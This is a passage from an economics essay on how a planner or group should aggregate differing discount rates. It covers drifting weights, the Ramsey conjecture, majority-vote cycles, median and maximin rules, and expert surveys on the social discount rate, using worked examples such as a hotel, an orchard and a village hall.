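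Some evidence suggests that households behave as if they kept their first plan. Adams and colleagues (2014) tested whether fixed weights and a single common discount factor could explain household spending, and strongly rejected that explanation. They found considerable support for a model that Millner and Heal identify with the drifting weights, but Adams and colleagues read the result as evidence that households are inconsistent over time. The finding concerns what couples buy, so it cannot settle whether the impatient partner is getting a fair deal.

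### The charge that the first date rules all the others

Many economists judge policies for people with present bias by what those people wanted at the first date. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2017), in *On Time-Consistent Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, refuse to give the initial self this "dictatorial role". A similar objection applies to a planner that keeps its first plan for a group. On this argument, the people it serves at later dates have as good a claim to guide it as those it served at the first date, so it has no reason to follow only the preferences held at the first date.

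If the people and their attitudes stay the same, the charge that the planner is overriding their present wishes in favour of old ones is weaker than it sounds. In year 2 Alice still wants to expand and Bob still does not. The planner carries over only the balance between them from year 0.

That balance depends heavily on which date counts as the first. Suppose the hotel had already been open for ten years when the planner made its plan. If the planner applied equal weights as of opening day, Alice would already have 99.9 percent of the weight and the planner would expand at once. An inheritance gives the twins a natural starting date, but a country or an old firm may have none.

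The charge is much stronger when people change or new ones arrive. Suppose Bob sells his half of the hotel to Carla in year 5, when his weight has fallen to 3 percent. If Carla takes over that weight, she has almost no say because of years before she arrived. She could at least have found this out before buying and offered less, but a child who inherits Bob's half has no such chance. If Bob keeps his half and becomes more patient in year 5, he still doesn't regain the weight he has lost.

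Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that a planner that keeps the plan must also keep the weights behind it. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have each argued that a rational person sometimes sticks to a plan because she adopted it, even if she would now prefer something else. A planner that reasoned this way could expand the hotel in year 2 while still giving the owners equal weight. The difference would appear in year 5 if Alice and Bob disagreed about a swimming pool that no one had thought of before. Drifting weights would give Alice's wishes 97 percent of the weight, while a planner that was only sticking to its plan to expand could weigh both owners' wishes equally.

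Philosophers disagree about whether such resolve is rational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gauthier and McClennen's version implies that a person who was paid yesterday for intending to drink a mild poison today should drink it, even though she would keep the money if she didn't. The hotel is a better case for resolve, because someone still gains if the planner keeps its word. Alice may have turned down other investments while she waited.

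### A fresh start for each generation

Millner and Heal proposed in 2015 that a planner should be time-consistent within a generation, which means letting the weights change over time, and time-invariant between generations, which means starting afresh.

Their example is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations and spends the income on public goods. In each generation, half the citizens care much more about later generations than the other half do. With drifting weights, the less generous half would lose nearly all influence after a few generations, whatever the people then alive thought. The planner would also act as if living citizens benefited from what their dead ancestors consumed. If the planner starts afresh in each generation, both halves always have a say.

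Millner and Heal admit that choosing afresh ignores the wishes of the dead, whose restraint is the reason there is any oil left. A planner could respect both the dead and the living only by using one fixed discount rate for all generations, which would disregard everyone who favoured a different rate.

In 2016 Millner and Heal were more cautious. They presented the fresh start as a likely description of how successive generations will behave, and said they were making no claim about whether it is right. They also described an alternative in which the planner adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live, using weights for each year of birth that it sets in advance. Such a planner is time-consistent and takes people born later into account from the start. But living people would have to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter.

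Generations overlap in families as they do in countries. Suppose a family sets up a trust in 2030 for four of its members. Two discount at 1 percent a year, and the other two, Hugo and Ivo, discount at 7 percent. The trustees start with equal weights and let them drift toward the patient members, so Hugo and Ivo receive more of their money early. By 2060 the patient members have about 43 percent of the weight each, and Hugo and Ivo have about 7 percent each. Then Hugo dies and his daughter Ida, who is as impatient as he was, takes his place.

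If Ida inherits her father's weight, she receives less because of money he spent. If the trustees instead reset everyone to 25 percent when she joins, Ivo also gains, even though he has had thirty years of early payments and his brother's death is his only claim to more. In a large family, someone is born or dies almost every year, and the trustees would restart each time. They would then treat the patient members much as the restarting planner treated Bertha.

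The proposal works better if it separates people's attitudes to their own lives from their concern about later generations, instead of separating two groups of people. Millner and Heal show that a model can do this by using a different set of discount rates for each. For payments to members, the trustees would then count time from the date each person joined. Ida would start with a full weight of 25 percent, and the others would share the remaining 75 percent in their old proportions. The patient members would get 35 percent each and Ivo 5 percent.

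This treats Ida and Ivo sensibly, but it takes 8 percentage points from each of the patient members, who had accepted less money early in return for more later. The trustees could protect these members by setting aside a share for newcomers in 2030, but they would then have to decide at the outset how much people not yet born should count. Millner and Heal's 2016 alternative requires that decision, which their 2015 proposal was meant to avoid.

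The trustees also have to decide how much of the fund to leave to descendants. Under the proposal, they give every living member's view equal weight at every date. Suppose half the members always discount the welfare of later generations at 1 percent and half at 7 percent. In 2030 the trustees plan for the fund to use a discount rate of about 1 percent in 2130. The members of 2130 will have the same mix of views, but they will start from 4 percent and may spend some of what the founders meant to preserve.

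The founders could try to prevent this by writing a limit into the trust deed, or they could foresee it and spend more themselves. Whether later members would wrong anyone by spending the money depends on what earlier members were promised. If a patient member went without payments for decades because the trustees promised her children a larger fund, the trustees owe those children something. If the founders merely thought that people in 2130 ought to save more, it is hard to see why their opinion should outweigh that of the people alive then.

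## Dividing goods between patient and impatient people

When people can divide a good, as the siblings can divide their timber money, a difference in patience is a reason to trade as well as a source of conflict.

Suppose Grace and Felix own an orchard that earns $100,000 a year, and neither can borrow or save anywhere else. Grace's discount factor is 0.98 a year and Felix's is 0.95. At first each takes $50,000 every year. As with Nora and Otto, both gain if Grace, who is more patient, gives Felix money this year and gets more back next year, for example $100 for the $96 she gave. They can keep trading until their consumption has shifted so much that both would exchange money between the two years at the same rate.

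### The efficient split

A plan is efficient if no other plan would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. A planner can find the efficient plans by adding up Grace's and Felix's utilities with different pairs of weights. The calculation is easiest with logarithmic utility, where a given percentage rise in consumption always adds the same amount of utility and an extra dollar is worth 1/c to someone who consumes c. In each year t, the planner divides the money so that the last dollar adds equally to the total whoever gets it:

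w₁ × 0.98ᵗ / c₁ = w₂ × 0.95ᵗ / c₂

Here w₁ and c₁ are Grace's weight and consumption, and w₂ and c₂ are Felix's. Rearranging gives

c₁ / c₂ = (w₁ / w₂) × (0.98 / 0.95)ᵗ

So Grace's consumption grows by about 3.2 percent a year relative to Felix's. The orchard's income drops out of the equation, so the shares in a given year don't depend on whether the year is good or bad.

| Years from now | Grace's share with equal weights | Grace's share if they trade from equal incomes |
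|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 58% | 35% |
| 30 | 72% | 50% |
| 50 | 83% | 65% |
| 100 | 96% | 90% |

The plan with equal weights is efficient, but Felix would never agree to it in a trade, because it gives him half the income this year and less than half in every later year. He would do better to keep his $50,000 a year. If the two trade freely, Felix starts with about $71,000 and gets more than half the income for about 30 years. Felix values this outcome as much as a steady $55,600 a year, and Grace values it as much as a steady $53,900.

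Free trade here leads to the same plan as giving Felix two and a half times Grace's weight. A planner would get the same ratio by multiplying each person's utility by one minus their discount factor, the rescaling that changed the best plan for Alice and Bob's hotel. So with logarithmic utility and equal starting incomes, the rescaled sum has a justification it lacked for the hotel, because maximizing it gives the plan Felix and Grace would reach by trading.

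### The group's discount rate

Someone might offer Grace and Felix an investment that takes a little of the orchard's income in one year and returns more the next. To decide whether it is worthwhile, they need a discount rate for their joint income. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that it is an average of the individual rates:

group's rate = (δ₁T₁ + δ₂T₂ + …) / (T₁ + T₂ + …)

Each δ is a person's discount rate, and each T is that person's tolerance for swings in consumption, defined as −u′(c)/u″(c). Roughly, T measures how many dollars a person's consumption must change by before an extra dollar becomes noticeably more or less valuable to them. With logarithmic utility, T is simply the amount consumed. Under the plan with equal weights, the group's rate therefore starts at 3.5 percent, halfway between 2 and 5, and falls to 2.5 percent after 50 years and 2.1 percent after 100. (With this utility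 function, it matches the rate from the averaged discount function for a common stream.)

Tolerance matters because people who can bear swings in consumption are more willing to give up money in one year and receive it in another. Take a woman with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 5 percent, and a man with a rate of 20 percent for whom an extra dollar loses 10 percent of its value when his consumption rises by 1 percent. If each consumes $50,000, her tolerance is 50,000 and his is 5,000. The group's rate, which is the average weighted by tolerance, is 6.4 percent, compared with a plain average of 12.5 percent. The man's rate counts for less because he dislikes swings so much that he would take little part in any shift of income between years. Gollier and Zeckhauser use the same two kinds of people to show that a group can become more patient as it gets richer. Most of any extra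 income goes to the woman because she is more tolerant of swings, so her weight in the average rises.

The formula holds when each person's lifetime utility is a sum over time and the group keeps to an efficient division. It also assumes that the group's income is certain, arrives in fixed amounts and cannot be stored. Gollier and Zeckhauser add two conditions for the rate to fall over time: each person discounts at a constant rate, and people become more tolerant of swings in consumption as they consume more. The second condition is a common assumption, since a loss of $1,000 usually matters less to someone with more to spend. Patient people consume more as time passes, so their tolerance rises, which increases their weight in the average. If tolerance did not depend on consumption, the group's rate would stay constant.

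When total income is steady, a person's consumption rises while their discount rate is below the group's current rate and falls once it is above. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, individual rates average 5 percent, but the group's rate starts at 7.5 percent, because the most impatient people consume the most at first, and falls to about 2 percent after a century. Someone with a rate of 4 percent would therefore consume more each year for several decades, then less each year.

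A falling rate need not make the planner change the plan here, as it did for Nora and Otto's trip. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2003) point out in *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, an earlier version of their paper, that people who discount exponentially will not want to change their own saving and loan contracts as time passes. Grace and Felix can each follow their own plan without anyone having to recalculate a joint one.

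### A resource that grows

The orchard's income doesn't depend on what its owners do, but a fishery's does, because the fish that people leave in the water breed. Heal and Millner study a planner who decides how much a group takes from such a resource each year and how to divide it. They find that the stock eventually settles at the level where the return from leaving a little more to grow equals the lowest discount rate in the group. By then the most patient person consumes everything the resource yields.

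Suppose Grace and Felix own a lake that can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. A small stock grows by 10 percent a year, and growth slows as the lake fills up, until it stops at 1,000 tonnes. At Felix's discount rate of 5 percent, the best long-run stock is 250 tonnes, which allows a catch of about 19 tonnes a year. At Grace's rate of 2 percent, the best stock is 400 tonnes, which allows a catch of 24 tonnes. An efficient plan for both of them ends with 400 tonnes in the lake, more than Felix alone would have left, and nearly the whole catch going to Grace.

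With logarithmic utility, the shares change at the same speed as they do for the orchard, however fast the fish breed. In other cases, the group's rate depends on what a planner wants to use it for. Heal and Millner ask what discount rate a single imaginary owner would need to choose the same total consumption as the group. In one of their simulations, half the people discount at 2 percent and half at 4 percent, but the owner's rate starts above 4 percent. This rate also offsets the difference between the owner's tolerance for swings and the group's, so it does not measure anyone's impatience. In the long run it still falls to 2 percent, provided the resource can grow fast enough to reach a steady level.

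### The Ramsey conjecture

Economists suspected long before these models that patient people would end up with most of the wealth. Pakhnin traces the idea to John Rae, who argued in 1834 that people with a weak desire to accumulate become poor and people with a strong one become rich. The best-known version is in the last two pages of Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928).

Ramsey imagined families that live forever, each with its own constant discount rate. Every family needed a minimum income to survive, and above a much higher income, which he called bliss, extra income would add nothing to its enjoyment. Families with discount rates below the interest rate would save until they reached bliss. Families with higher rates would spend their savings and borrow until they had just enough to live on. Society would end up divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss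 and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Later economists usually leave out bliss, which makes the result more extreme. Patient families never have enough, so they keep saving, and the growing supply of capital lowers the interest rate. Once the interest rate falls below a family's discount rate, that family starts to spend its savings. This continues until the interest rate equals the discount rate of the most patient family, which by then owns all the capital.

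Two models confirm this outcome but differ in what happens to everyone else. In Truman Bewley's 1982 model, people can borrow against all their future income. The impatient borrow to consume more early on, and their repayments eventually take everything they earn. Pakhnin says, informally, that everyone except the most patient person starves to death. In Robert Becker's 1980 model, nobody can borrow. The impatient end up with no capital but keep their wages. If capital earns 30 percent of national income, workers still share the other 70 percent, which may be far above subsistence.

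| | Bewley (1982) | Becker (1980) |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Against all future income | None |
| The most patient family in the long run | Consumes everything | Owns all capital and earns a wage |
| Everyone else in the long run | Consumes nothing | Lives on wages |
| Could trade make some people better off at no one's expense? | No | Yes, through loans |

Becker described a stable outcome but did not show that an economy would reach it. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, review examples in which it does not. If people make choices in separate periods, such as once a year, wealth can move in cycles or chaotically, and even the most patient household can repeatedly run out of capital. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* reports a similar cycle when people may borrow against two periods of future wages. Mitra and Sorger prove that if time is continuous, as Ramsey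 had assumed, the cycles disappear and the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. They also show that the ban on borrowing wastes no output, since no other path would let society consume more at some dates without consuming less at others. That test measures only total consumption, though, and impatient people would still gain from loans that patient people would gladly make.

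The proofs make the conjecture look like a better guide to real societies than it is. Pakhnin stresses that a tiny difference in patience is enough to separate the rich from the destitute, but the separation would take a very long time. If Felix's discount factor were 0.979 instead of 0.95, Grace's share under equal weights would take about 3,000 years to reach 96 percent.

The models also treat a family as one person who never dies. In the same paper, Ramsey considered the alternative, in which people start their working lives with nothing and leave nothing behind. The impatient then borrow when young and repay when old, and each generation starts over. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin let new people keep arriving without any wealth, and find that Ramsey's division is only one of two possible kinds of long-run outcome.

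### Is it acceptable to impoverish the impatient?

After Grace and Felix trade, Felix's side of the family receives about $10,000 a year by year 100 and $2,300 by year 150. Both owners agreed to the plan and preferred it to equal payments, so there is a good case that it is fair between them.

Heal and Millner also argue for keeping to such a plan later. Because the plan is efficient, any change that helps one person hurts another, who can appeal to the original agreement. A rule requiring unanimous consent for changes will therefore protect the plan forever. This gives Grace security, which she needs because she gave up money for 30 years in return for later income. But the same rule would protect any efficient division, including one in which Grace had seized the whole orchard on the first day. The rule is fair only to the extent that the original agreement was, so the case for the plan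 depends on Felix having consented to it.

Felix's consent is good enough for his own lifetime. Even if his later self is in some sense a different person, as philosophers have suggested, that person is not badly treated, since he still gets about $42,000 in year 40 and $35,000 in year 50. Serious hardship comes later and falls on heirs who did not consent.

Felix could reply that nobody owes his grandchildren an orchard. If he had sold his half and spent the money, they would have had no claim against the buyer. That is a fair answer in Becker's model, where the heirs inherit less but still have their wages, but a poor one in Bewley's, where an ancestor can pledge the wages of people who have not been born. Most legal systems do not let parents do this, and heirs can usually refuse debts larger than the estate. Treating the family as a single borrower obscures the difference between inheriting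 less and inheriting debt, and Ramsey himself noted that people are less interested in their heirs than in themselves. A limit on borrowing may therefore be justified because it protects descendants, even if it is inefficient by the standards of the people who sign the contract.

A planner could also set a floor on consumption. Suppose Grace and Felix's agreement guarantees each side at least $20,000 a year. Without the guarantee, Felix's side would fall below that after 74 years. If Felix takes less in earlier years to keep Grace as well off as before, he starts with about $69,900 instead of $71,400. The plan is then worth as much to him as a steady $54,600 a year, instead of $55,600, so he keeps most of what he gained from trading. In year 100, his heirs receive twice what they would have had without the floor.

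The floor costs little because Felix discounts the distant years so heavily that he can protect them with a small sacrifice now, while Grace accepts a modest payment for giving up part of her later share. A higher floor costs more, and a floor of $50,000 would rule out the trade. If Grace had to cover any shortfall, Felix could spend freely in the early years and leave her to support his heirs, so the planner should collect his contributions early, as a compulsory pension does. On these figures the case for a modest floor is strong. Its cost of about $1,000 a year reflects only the preferences of Felix and Grace. The heirs would gladly see Felix pay it, but they count in that calculation only through his heavily discounted concern for them.

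### Why trade fails for a common stream

Trade works for the orchard because Grace and Felix can take different amounts in the same year. Pakhnin compares a meadow with a fishing ground to show what happens when ownership is harder to divide. Villagers can split a meadow into plots, and each owner can graze cattle at a pace that suits their patience. Fish swim from one plot to another, so the village has to limit the total catch. It can hand out quotas and let people trade them, which will determine who catches the fish. But no market sets the total, and patient villagers will want a smaller catch than impatient ones.

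Credit can sometimes settle even this dispute. If the villagers sell their fish and can all borrow and lend at the same interest rate, they should all want the catches that make the fishery most valuable at that rate. The impatient can then borrow against future sales, and the patient can lend their earnings. If they cannot borrow, they will disagree again.

Credit helps much less with the wood the sister and brother own, because nobody can lend or borrow a summer's enjoyment of it. The sister could still pay her brother to accept the ten-year wait. He would lose only 0.3 units by waiting, so a little of the timber money would probably be enough.

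Two people can make that bargain because either can refuse it. To protect its climate, a country would need a similar bargain among millions of people, and a stable climate benefits them whether or not they have paid for it. Each citizen therefore has a reason to understate how much they value it and let others pay. Felix cannot gain by doing this with the orchard, because he gets Grace's money this year only if he promises her more next year. Without prices that reflect how much people value the later climate, the country has to choose a single path of emissions for everyone by some means other than trade.

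## Settling on one discount rate by vote, median or unanimity

A country that cannot reach a single path of emissions by trade can still vote on one. Voting is attractive because nobody has to choose weights or compare one person's utility with another's. But when people vote on whole plans, there may be, for every plan, a majority that prefers some other plan.

### Why no plan is safe from a majority

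Suppose Petra, Milo and Ines run a village hall and have $196,000 to spend on it over three decades. Unspent money earns no interest. All three get the same logarithmic utility from each decade's spending and differ only in patience. Petra's discount factor is 0.9 per decade, Milo's is 0.6 and Ines's is 0.3, so the weight they give to later utility falls by about 1, 5 and 11 percent a year. Each would like spending to shrink by his or her own factor from one decade to the next:

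| Favourite plan of | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra (patient) | $72,000 | $65,000 | $59,000 |
| Milo (median) | $100,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Ines (impatient) | $141,000 | $42,000 | $13,000 |

A Condorcet winner is a plan that would beat every other plan in a two-way majority vote. Only Milo's plan could be one here, because any other plan must divide the money between some pair of neighbouring decades differently from the way he would. If it leaves more for the later decade than he wants, he and Ines can outvote Petra to move a little to the earlier one. If it leaves less, he and Petra can outvote Ines to move a little to the later one.

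But Milo's plan loses too. Someone can propose taking $4,000 from the middle decade and adding $2,000 to each end. Ines votes for this because she gets more now, and Petra because she gets more in the third decade. The proposal is worth as much to Petra as an extra $110 in the fund, and as much to Ines as an extra $560. Further proposals can then lead the group back to where it began:

| Winning plan (in thousands) | Losing plan (in thousands) | Majority |
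|---|---|---|
| 102, 56, 38 | 100, 60, 36 (Milo's) | Petra and Ines |
| 104, 58, 34 | 102, 56, 38 | Milo and Ines |
| 100, 60, 36 (Milo's) | 104, 58, 34 | Petra and Milo |

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the outcome. If the chair puts two of these plans to a vote and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins.

The example follows one that Pakhnin works out in algebra. Moving $1,000 to each end of Milo's plan, at a cost of $2,000 to the middle, changes the utility of a person with factor d by roughly

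(1 − d/0.6)² / 100

The square is zero for Milo and positive for anyone else, as it was in the proof of Jackson and Yariv's impossibility theorem. Larger shifts eventually stop helping, because extra spending adds less and less utility. Richard Boylan, John Ledyard and Richard McKelvey proved in 1996 that such votes have no Condorcet winner even when people differ only in their discount factors. De Donder and colleagues (2012) found that in votes on choices with several dimensions, for almost any proposal there is another that everyone except one voter prefers.

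### Ways to make the vote settle

The simplest fix, which Beck suggested in 1978, is to let people vote only on one another's favourite plans. Milo's plan then wins, because Ines supports it against Petra's and Petra supports it against Ines's. The vote is in effect about a single number, the discount factor, and everyone prefers a factor closer to their own. The drawback is that nobody may propose the plan with more money at both ends, although two of the three voters want it. That plan is nobody's favourite, since no constant discount factor would lead to it.

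Boylan and his co-authors added two political candidates who care only about winning. In each period, each candidate proposes a level of spending, and the group carries out the winner's proposal. If the game has a last period and everyone thinks ahead, the result is again the median voter's plan. Pakhnin finds this procedure needlessly complicated.

Gerald Kramer and Kenneth Shepsle had separately proposed a simpler approach in the 1970s, in which people vote on one dimension at a time and take the other decisions as given. Applied to the hall, this approach fails to single out one plan, because any division of the money can be an equilibrium. If all three voters expect to spend $60,000 and $36,000 in the later decades, they all vote to spend the remaining $100,000 now, because no later decade would get it. If they expect to spend $20,000 and $10,000 later, they all vote to spend $166,000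 now.

Kirill Borissov, Pakhnin and Clemens Puppe solved this in 2017 by having people vote on the share of the remaining money to spend. In the first decade Petra wants to spend 37 percent, Milo 51 percent and Ines 72 percent, so the group spends the median share, 51 percent, or $100,000. In the second decade they want to spend 53, 62.5 and 77 percent, so the group spends 62.5 percent of the remaining $96,000, or $60,000. It spends the rest in the third decade and so follows Milo's plan exactly.

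Petra and Ines would still both like to make a deal in which Petra votes for slightly more spending in the first decade and Ines votes for less in the second. But by the second decade Ines has had her extra money and would rather join Milo in voting for more. So the procedure is stable partly because it prevents voters from making promises to each other. A parliament in which parties keep long-term bargains might not settle on the median.

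The median also ignores how far the other voters are from the middle. If Ines became so impatient that her factor fell to 0.1, the plan would not change. It also doesn't guarantee much concern for the distant future. In the models behind the Ramsey conjecture, market interest rates end up at the rate of the most patient member of the population. Pakhnin notes that the median rate is usually well above that. A government that follows the median voter could therefore give later generations less weight than the market does.

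### When it pays to misstate one's patience

Suppose the three write down their discount factors and a planner applies the median. Petra cannot gain by lying. If she writes 1 instead of her true factor of 0.9, the median is still 0.6. She could change it only by writing a number below 0.6, which would make the plan worse for her. By the same reasoning, Ines and Milo cannot gain by lying either.

Averaging the factors also gives 0.6 if everyone is honest, but it gives them reasons to lie. Petra can raise the average to 0.63 by claiming a factor of 1, and Ines can lower it to 0.5 by claiming 0. If both lie, Milo, who likes the honest average, has to lie too, claiming 0.8 to restore it.

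When goods can be divided, the temptation to lie about one's patience depends on how people share them. Under the efficient plan with equal weights for the orchard, Felix's share of the income starts at half and then shrinks. If he claimed to be as patient as Grace, he would get half every year. Millner and Heal show that in a shared fund only one set of weights removes this temptation while keeping the plan efficient. A person's weight rises with the discount rate they declare, and each person spends exactly what they would choose if they managed an equal share of the fund alone. So a planner who cannot observe people's patience, and who wants an efficient plan that gives no one a reason to lie, can do no better than to divide the money equally and let each person manage their share, which is not possible for the village hall because it cannot be divided.

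### Judging a plan by whoever values it least

A planner can also respect disagreement without voting or adding. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, derive three rules from different sets of conditions, which vary in how far the planner may compare utilities and in how much fairness between generations it must show:

- The utilitarian rule takes a weighted sum of the discounted values.
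- The maximin rule gives a plan the lowest value that any principal puts on it, and chooses the plan for which this lowest value is highest.
- The multi-utilitarian rule considers several sets of weights and judges a plan by the weighted sum that makes it look worst.

For maximin, the values need a common scale. An earlier draft by Chambers and Echenique multiplies each person's total by one minus their discount factor, the rescaling from the hotel example, so that a steady stream is worth the same to everyone. Applying the same idea to the hall's three decades gives these plans:

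| Rule | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $97,000 | $58,000 | $41,000 |
| Median | $100,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Maximin | $72,000 | $65,000 | $59,000 |

The sum and the median give nearly the same plan, but the sum leaves more for the third decade because Petra still cares about it. Maximin gives Petra her favourite plan because every plan considered spends more early than late, and on the common scale the most patient person values such a plan less than the others do.

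Maximin does not always favour patience. Suppose the hall would provide a steady stream of utility if nothing changed, and the group considers two options. It could invest, giving up 10 units in the first decade to gain 25 in the third, or it could borrow, gaining 10 units in the first decade and losing 25 in the third.

| | Petra | Milo | Ines | Plain sum | Majority vote | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
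| Invest | +10.25 | −1 | −7.75 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Borrow | −10.25 | +1 | +7.75 | Reject | Accept | Reject |

A maximin planner rejects both the investment and the loan that is its exact opposite, because each makes somebody worse off than the steady stream would. A multi-utilitarian planner might also reject both if it cannot decide between the plain sum and the rescaled one, and so judges each change by whichever is less favourable. It would then reject the investment based on the rescaled sum and the loan based on the plain sum.

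This caution favours steadiness, which sometimes requires action. Suppose the roof will fail in the third decade and everyone will lose 25 units, unless the group repairs it now for 10. On the common scale, Petra would lose 7.5 from the failure and Ines would lose 7.2 from the repair, so a maximin planner repairs the roof. Milo and Ines would outvote Petra and let it fail.

In the draft, maximin rests mainly on two conditions. The first is a preference for smoothness, meaning that mixing two equally good streams never produces a worse one. The second is a weakened form of stationarity. If a plan is at least as good as a steady stream, it remains so when the planner postpones it by one period and fills the gap with the steady amount. The utilitarian rule rests instead on an independence condition, roughly that adding the same benefits to two plans never changes their ranking.

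A planner that satisfies the weakened stationarity can still go back on its plans. Suppose Nora and Otto, with yearly factors of 0.9 and 0.5, can get either 20 units each now or 100 units each in five years. On the common scale, the lowest value is 2.0 (Nora's) for the early benefit and 1.6 (Otto's) for the later one, so a maximin planner takes the 20 units now. Now suppose a good year worth 20 units to each comes before either option. At the start of that year, the planner prefers the later benefit by 7.3 to 3.8, because the good year raises Otto's total above Nora's under either option, so only Nora's total affects the choice. Once the year is over, the planner chooses again and takes the 20 units.

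Maximin also gives people with extreme views great power. A single principal who cares about nothing after this year could block every investment that starts from a steady stream, however many others would gain. That may be tolerable for three people who share a hall and could otherwise walk away, but it is hard to defend for a country.

### Unanimity that survives a change of discount rate

Other economists keep a single constant discount rate for the planner and weaken the Pareto principle. Their motive is that people can agree on a plan for incompatible reasons. Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, give the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child. With equal weights, their figures come to the following:

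| | Years with a young child | Years with a grown child | Discount factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | +1.96 | −2 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| He | −1.9 | +18 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Suppose a woman and a man would both rather not have a child. She opposes it because she worries about the distant years, and he opposes it because he gives those years little weight. If each used the other's discount factor, both would want the child. Billot and Qu call this kind of agreement spurious and think a planner has no duty to follow it.

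Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, use a similar test in a condition they call consensus Pareto. It requires the planner to follow a shared preference only if every principal would still hold it when using any other principal's discount factor. They argue that upbringing and income shape people's patience, so a society should not treat people as fully responsible for their own rates.

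Even under this modest condition, a planner with a constant rate must adopt one person's discount factor, not an average, when people's discount factors all differ and their tastes are varied enough. For example, Nora and Otto each gain from their shared change of +47, −140 and +100 units whichever of their two factors they use to value it. The condition therefore applies, but a planner using the average factor of 0.7 would wrongly refuse the change. Unlike in Jackson and Yariv's theorem, the planner can take everyone's tastes into account while using only one person's discount factor.

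If the planner must also treat people alike and avoid sudden jumps when someone's preferences change slightly, Hayashi and Lombardi show that it has to give everyone's tastes equal weight and choose the discount factor by a generalised median. For a group of n people, the planner adds n − 1 imaginary voters, each with a factor of 0 or 1, and takes the median of the whole list. For the hall, it adds two. One at 0 and one at 1 give Milo's 0.6, two at 1 give Petra's 0.9, and two at 0 give Ines's 0.3. With 100 citizens, a planner could always use the factor of the tenth most patient person. The conditions therefore require a fixed rank in the order of patience but leave the choice of rank open. For the sister and brother who own the wood, the planner can choose only her 0.99 or his 0.93, and nothing in between.

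Billot and Qu do obtain an average by weakening the condition further. They apply it only to plans that differ in the same two periods, so it doesn't cover changes like Nora and Otto's, which affect three periods. A planner with a constant rate can then use a weighted average of the individuals' discount factors.

The drawback of all these conditions is clearest with private goods. When Grace gives Felix $96 and gets $100 back a year later, both gain only because their rates differ. At Felix's factor of 0.95, the $100 would be worth $95 to Grace, and she would refuse. The trade therefore fails the consensus test, and a planner could forbid it without breaking the rule. Yet the agreement is not spurious, since each of them lives with their own side of the trade. The weaker conditions make more sense for common streams, where nobody can take the early years and leave the later ones to someone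 else.

### Asking experts for a rate

Governments often ask economists, but seldom citizens, about discount rates. In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting. They asked each academic to imagine advising an international organisation on projects with effects more than 100 years away, and to recommend a rate for benefits already adjusted for risk.

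In Drupp and colleagues' survey of experts, the median recommended discount rate was 2 percent a year and the mean was 2.3 percent, with answers from 0 to 10 percent. Weitzman's earlier and much larger survey had a median of 3 percent, with answers from −3 to 27 percent. When Drupp and colleagues asked which rates the experts would find acceptable, more than three quarters could accept 2 percent, and 92 percent were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent.

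That is more agreement than the individual recommendations suggest, which is a good reason to ask people which rates they would accept as well as which they prefer. But present values still vary widely within the interval. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at 1 percent and $52,000 at 3 percent.

The experts' opinions about pure time preference varied especially widely. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. The choice between median and mean matters because a harm in 150 years keeps about 47 percent of its weight at 0.5 percent and 19 percent at 1.1 percent. Averaging the experts' discount factors instead of their rates would bring the rate close to zero in the very long run. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues have since extended this kind of survey to philosophers, and favour more inclusive and deliberative ways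 of making such decisions.

Millner and Heal used the answers about pure time preference to compare two ways for a committee to manage a shared fund. In the first, a planner divides spending efficiently among the members. In the second, each member gets a fixed share of spending and the members vote on the total. If the committee can bind itself to a plan, every member prefers the planner's division, except that the median member is indifferent when the planner can't observe members' true discount rates.

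If the committee cannot bind itself, the planner has to allow for its own later changes of mind, and the vote often does better. In one version of the model, with logarithmic utility and weights proportional to people's discount rates, the planner spends as if it discounted at the mean rate, while the vote follows the median. Most members prefer the vote whenever the mean is higher than the median, which can happen when a few members are very impatient. Using the economists' answers, Millner and Heal found that a majority preferred the vote in every case they tried. They suggest a pure rate of about 0.5 percent for governments that cannot commit themselves.

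That recommendation treats the economists as if they were the members of the committee. If their answers are estimates of a correct rate, the case for the median is instead that it is hard to manipulate and that a few extreme answers barely move it.

Experts who see their answers as judgements might also doubt them. In 2020 Antony Millner proposed a model of "non-dogmatic" planners, who each have a view about time preference but accept that it may change. In a simple version, one planner discounts at 0.1 percent, as Stern did, and another at 1.5 percent, as Nordhaus did. Each thinks she has a 1 percent chance every year of switching to the other's view, and values the future as her later self would. They still disagree completely about next year. But for the distant future both rates approach 0.58 percent, because neither planner can predict which view she will hold by then. If the chance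 of switching is 10 percent a year, both rates approach 0.78 percent.

Millner's planners thus agree about the far future without a vote, but whether they should depends on why they expect to change their minds. A planner has good reason to give weight to her later opinion if she expects to learn something, but none if she expects to grow careless with age or give in to fashionable colleagues.

### Are groups more patient than their members?

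In the theory of voting, groups are only as patient as their median member, but experiments suggest that real groups are more patient. Pakhnin describes a study by Shapiro (2010) in which 176 people chose between payments on different dates, alone or by unanimous agreement. Weekly discount factors were 2 percent higher for pairs than for individuals, and 4 percent higher for groups of four. In an experiment with 555 people, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2019) also found more patience in groups of three that had to decide unanimously.

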